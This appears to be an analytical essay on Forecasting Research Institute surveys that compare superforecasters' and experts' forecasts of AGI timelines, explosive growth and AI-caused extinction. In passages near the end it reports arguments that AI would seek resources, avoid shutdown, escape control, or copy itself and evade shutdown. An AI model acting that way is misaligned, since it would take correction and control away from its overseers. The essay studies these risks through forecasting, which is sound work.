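The scenarios describe what AI could do at no more than human cost, and leave open how widely people would use it. These were the median forecasts of annual growth:

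| US GDP growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, overall forecast | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–2029, rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049, overall forecast | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–2049, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts are slightly above the 2.0% typical of official and private medium-run forecasts. Even under rapid progress, expected growth rose only to about 4%, a rate the United States has reached before. Economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population and the gradual effects of earlier technologies. The AI experts' median 90th-percentile forecast under rapid progress was 9.3% for 2045–2049. These forecasts are five-year averages for one rich country, so they don't directly answer the XPT's question about a single year of world growth. But like the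 superforecasters' low ratio of TAI to AGI, they suggest that most respondents could imagine extremely capable AI without explosive growth.

Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance in the forecasts by source. For growth by 2030, disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for 0.3% of the variance, while disagreement between people forecasting the same scenario accounted for 16.1%. Most of the rest was presumably individuals' uncertainty about their own forecasts. On these figures, experts disagree far more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will be developed.

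### The dispute over the three scenarios

FRI had used the same scenarios in LEAP in 2025, and critics found faults in the question. Even the slow-progress scenario required substantial advances, such as household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. No option described less progress, so anyone who expected no progress had to choose it too. A co-author of the report replied that the question asked only for the best match and was not meant to cover extreme possibilities, but agreed that FRI should make this clear when presenting the results.

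A more serious complaint was that FRI had asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each scenario, then reported their answers as probabilities. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panellist who expects 23% of the others to choose rapid progress has not said that rapid progress has a 23% chance. FRI accepted this and corrected the report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose that scenario.

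The correction does not change the growth forecasts under each scenario, but broad scenarios weaken the finding about disagreement. Two people can both choose slow progress while picturing very different AI, and the calculation then counts the difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. The share due to capabilities is therefore probably higher than 0.3%. Still, about half of the 16.1% would have to be misclassified for capabilities to matter as much as economic effects.

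### The case for much faster growth

One superforecaster who took part in both the XPT and the 2026 study expected much faster growth. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), this forecaster reports a median of 32% a year for US growth from 2030 to 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11% and a 90th percentile of 85%. Growing at 32% a year for twenty years would make the economy about 260 times as big, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5% a year.

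The forecaster argues that more people produce more output, and that AI able to do human work is equivalent to a very rapid increase in population. The main limit on growth would then be how fast factories can build robots, and manufacturing can expand by well over 20% a year. Slow adoption would not be much of an obstacle, because companies run mostly by AI could start up and displace the old ones without hiring people. The forecaster suspects that other participants relied too much on historical growth rates, or assumed that AI would improve until 2030 and then stop. The AI experts may also have been unusually cautious, since only 30 people from a list of 2,209 in the industry took part.

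This is a good objection to anyone who accepts the rapid scenario and still predicts 3.5% growth in the late 2040s. If AI and robots can do most work more cheaply than people, the sceptic needs to explain what would still be scarce. Energy, minerals, land and permission to build are possible answers, and any one of them could slow growth for years. The forecaster's 10th percentile of 11% therefore looks too confident, because it leaves less than a one-in-ten chance that these obstacles together would keep average growth below that rate.

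The Forecasting Research Institute expects to learn more in 2030, when the XPT's questions on slower economic indicators resolve. The labour-force participation question may not be very informative by then. Even under rapid AI progress, experts in the 2026 study expected the US participation rate to fall only from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attributed just half of that fall to AI.

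## How timeline and growth forecasts relate to estimates of catastrophe

The superforecasters expected AGI later than the AI experts did and thought explosive growth much less likely. They also thought AI much less likely to kill people on a vast scale. In the XPT, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included any fall of the population below 5,000. Hadshar gives these medians for disasters caused by AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 domain experts:

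| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Despite their low figures, the superforecasters were still concerned about AI. They put the chance of a catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons by 2100 at 4%, about twice their figure for AI, but the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.074%, only a fifth of their figure for AI. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

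Longer AGI timelines should lower the risk of catastrophe by 2100 because they leave less time for AGI to do harm. The medians show some sign of this. The domain experts' median probability of extinction from AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. But the eightfold gap for 2100 remained even though the experts' probability of AGI by then, on the Bostrom question, was less than 1.2 times the superforecasters'.

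### Extinction risk with and without AGI by 2070

In the postmortem survey, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI, or growth-defined TAI, had arrived by 2070, and then to estimate the risk of extinction. The first row below gives the tournament forecasts of people who took the survey, with no such assumption:

| Extinction risk | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
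| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, given growth-defined TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, given growth-defined TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

A forecaster's overall risk is the average of the risk with AGI and the risk without it, weighted by how likely each case is. If A is AGI by 2070 and E is extinction by 2100, then

P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(E given not A).

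The superforecasters' median forecast for AGI by 2070 was 13%, and they put the risk in futures with AGI at 1%. Those futures therefore contribute 0.13 percentage points to their total risk estimate of 0.225%. The other 0.095 points must come from the 87% of futures without AGI, which implies a risk of about 0.11% in those futures. The domain experts gave AGI by 2070 a 20% chance, and the same calculation implies a 1% risk without it, equal to the superforecasters' estimate for futures with AGI.

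If the superforecasters had accepted the experts' 20% probability of AGI by 2070 but kept their own view of the dangers, their total risk estimate would have risen only to about 0.29%. Even if they had been certain of AGI by 2070, it would have been 1%, half the experts' figure. If the experts had accepted the superforecasters' 13%, their total would have fallen from 2% to 1.65%. Exchanging AGI probabilities changes either total by a factor of only 1.2 or 1.3, but the experts' total was about nine times the superforecasters'. Most of the gap must therefore come from beliefs about how dangerous the future would be with or without AGI by 2070.

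Timelines can still matter a lot. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate Hadshar lists for comparison, gave a 65% chance that AI systems capable of strategic planning would be feasible by 2070. He multiplied this by 80%, 40% and 65% for three further steps, ending with AI that seeks power and does very great damage, and got about 14%. Replacing his 65% with 13%, the lower of the two XPT groups' survey answers for AGI, would reduce the result to 2.7%. Timelines explain little of the gap in the XPT because the other group's answer, 20%, was fairly close.

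The calculation has several weaknesses. It treats medians as if they were one person's probabilities, and it combines overall risk estimates from the tournament with conditional estimates from the later survey. "No AGI by 2070" also includes futures where AGI arrives in 2075, so some of the extra risk the experts assign to that case may reflect their shorter timelines.

The difference in wording is a bigger problem. Tournament participants forecast extinction caused by AI, but in the survey FRI asked for "the probability of human extinction" without naming a cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from all causes by 2100 was 1%, the same as their survey answer given AGI. Some may have meant that AGI would add nothing to the total. If so, their estimate of the danger from AGI was below 1%, and when AGI arrives would matter even less to them.

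Much of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters about what would follow AGI seems to be about how quickly it would follow. Given AGI by 2070, the experts' estimate of extinction risk is six times the superforecasters' for the period up to 2100, but only a little over twice theirs for the period up to 2200. Superforecasters place two-thirds of the risk up to 2200 in the years after 2100, while the experts place only a seventh there.

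Differing forecasts of explosive growth explain even less of the gap in extinction estimates than differing AGI forecasts do. Replacing the superforecasters' 3.75% forecast for growth-defined TAI with the experts' 15% would raise their total extinction estimate to only 0.32%. The experts also thought extinction was half as likely after growth-defined TAI as after AGI, possibly because such fast growth would be a sign that people still control the AI.

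### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI to work out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had suggested many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

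The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the probability of "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which included extinction as well as a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the attention that governments and the public had begun to give AI risk after GPT-4, rather than anything the sceptics had told them.

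The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Doubt that such AI will arrive therefore does not explain why the sceptics gave lower estimates of catastrophe. The camps may still have had different timelines, because someone who expects such AI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2085 could both give 90% for 2100.

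The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450, and three of them answered "never". Sceptics thought that some important tasks would need people long after AI could do most cognitive work, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, against 4% for the concerned group. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether displacement would include people following the advice of trustworthy AI, or gradually turning into AI themselves. The answer could change the date by centuries, so 2450 is at best a rough sign that sceptics expected slow change.

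At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. These were extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low well-being, with people in a typical country rating their lives below 4 out of 10.

| At least one bad outcome from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
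| At any time in the 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' first three figures add up to almost 40%, not 30%, because medians don't necessarily add up. Over a thousand years, the two groups' totals look close, and they differ mainly in when they expected the harm. But they also worried about different outcomes. The sceptics thought the most likely bad outcome before 2100 was people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state. The concerned group thought it was AI deliberately causing extinction, which they gave a 12% chance and the sceptics gave 0.02%. Despite their similar totals, the groups probably disagreed widely about how many people would survive.

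### Growth forecasts and individual estimates of risk

In the adversarial collaboration, participants who thought very fast economic growth was more likely also tended to give higher estimates of existential catastrophe, with a correlation of 0.72 across all 22 participants. Each participant estimated the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, the same threshold as in growth-defined TAI. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and the lowest estimate in the concerned group (15%) was above the highest among the sceptics (11.2%).

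The correlation between this forecast and estimates of risk is weaker evidence than it seems that expecting transformative AI makes people fear it, because FRI chose participants who were at opposite extremes on risk. Any belief that differs between the two groups will correlate with risk estimates across the whole sample, even if it is unrelated to them within either group. The forecast also combines timing with expected economic effects.

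Participants also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if explosive growth occurred, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the risk each person's answers implied if it did not. The concerned group's median estimates were 26% with the growth and about 20% without it, while the sceptics' were 0.5% and 0.1%. If the sceptics adopted the concerned group's 43% chance of explosive growth and changed nothing else, their overall risk would be about 0.27%. If the concerned group adopted the sceptics' 2%, its risk would still be about 20%. Swapping growth forecasts would therefore leave almost the whole gap between the groups, much as swapping AGI probabilities did in the XPT.

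Of the 22 participants, ten thought explosive growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it and four expected no effect. Two concerned participants, whom FRI calls Vincent and Stella, interpreted such growth very differently. Vincent put the risk at 60% with explosive growth and 13.9% without it, reasoning that AI useful enough to transform the economy would have much in common with AI able to destroy humanity. Stella put the risk at 1% with explosive growth and 19.8% without it. The question's rules excluded output from AI outside human control, so Stella reasoned that this growth would show people had learned to control very powerful systems.

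Participants expected to learn even less from near-term growth. FRI asked how their estimates would change if US growth averaged at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. The median person in each camp expected no change. Some pointed out that the United States had grown that fast in the late 1990s, and more than half of each camp thought the figure irrelevant to AI risk. People may be bad at predicting how their own views will change, however. Concerned participants had mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of policy.

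### Why the two camps disagreed

In a closing survey, each camp summarised the other's best arguments much as the other camp had made them, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of their disagreement. The sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since people live in remote places and would defend themselves. They saw no good reason to think that AI would want to do it, and expected developers and governments to notice dangerous behaviour and respond. The concerned group thought that AI with almost any ambitious goal would try to gain resources and avoid shutdown, which could put it in conflict with people. They added that nobody knows how to give AI reliably safe goals, and that competition encourages companies to be careless.

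The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, but the concerned group's was 32%.

The two camps also calculated the risk differently. Sceptics typically listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that would have to go right for it to survive. One participant described the two methods in these terms. To illustrate with invented numbers, if five independent things must go wrong and each has a 30% chance, the risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If five independent things must go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity survives with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the risk is about 67%. Neither method is reliable, because the real steps are not independent. An AI that can escape human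 control is more likely to be able to complete the other steps towards extinction, and a government alarmed by one failure is more likely to prevent the next.

The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations. The most promising question for narrowing the gap by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The concerned group gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics 1%. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical pair's disagreement by about 5% on average, mostly because the concerned participant would worry less if no such finding had appeared.

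*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises an interview in which Karger described similar differences. Sceptics tend to see change as gradual and the world as resilient, while concerned experts expect abrupt change. The two groups also disagree about whether people can coordinate to regulate AI. These views affect forecasts of both timelines and risk. Someone who thinks the world usually changes slowly will expect AGI later, less growth from it and more time to correct mistakes. Timeline, growth and risk forecasts could therefore correlate strongly without one causing another.

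### Predicting other people's forecasts

Among both superforecasters and domain experts in the XPT, those who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of domain experts, a group of only five people, gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all domain experts. If people who are better at predicting other forecasters' answers are also more accurate about the distant future, these results favour the lower estimates.

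But as Hadshar points out, the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed many forecasts together, so they may simply know how their colleagues think.

Another reason for caution is that people often assume others think more or less as they do. Someone with an extreme view will then predict the group's views badly, even if their own view is correct. Karger and colleagues found something like this among the participants most worried about AI, who overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. That mistake would lower their reciprocal scores, whatever the true risk is.

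The same participants made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. This fits Karger and colleagues' suggestion that participants were looking for confirming evidence, but also a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only after several more decades of progress. The questions resolved by mid-2025 do not favour either explanation, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about existential risk.
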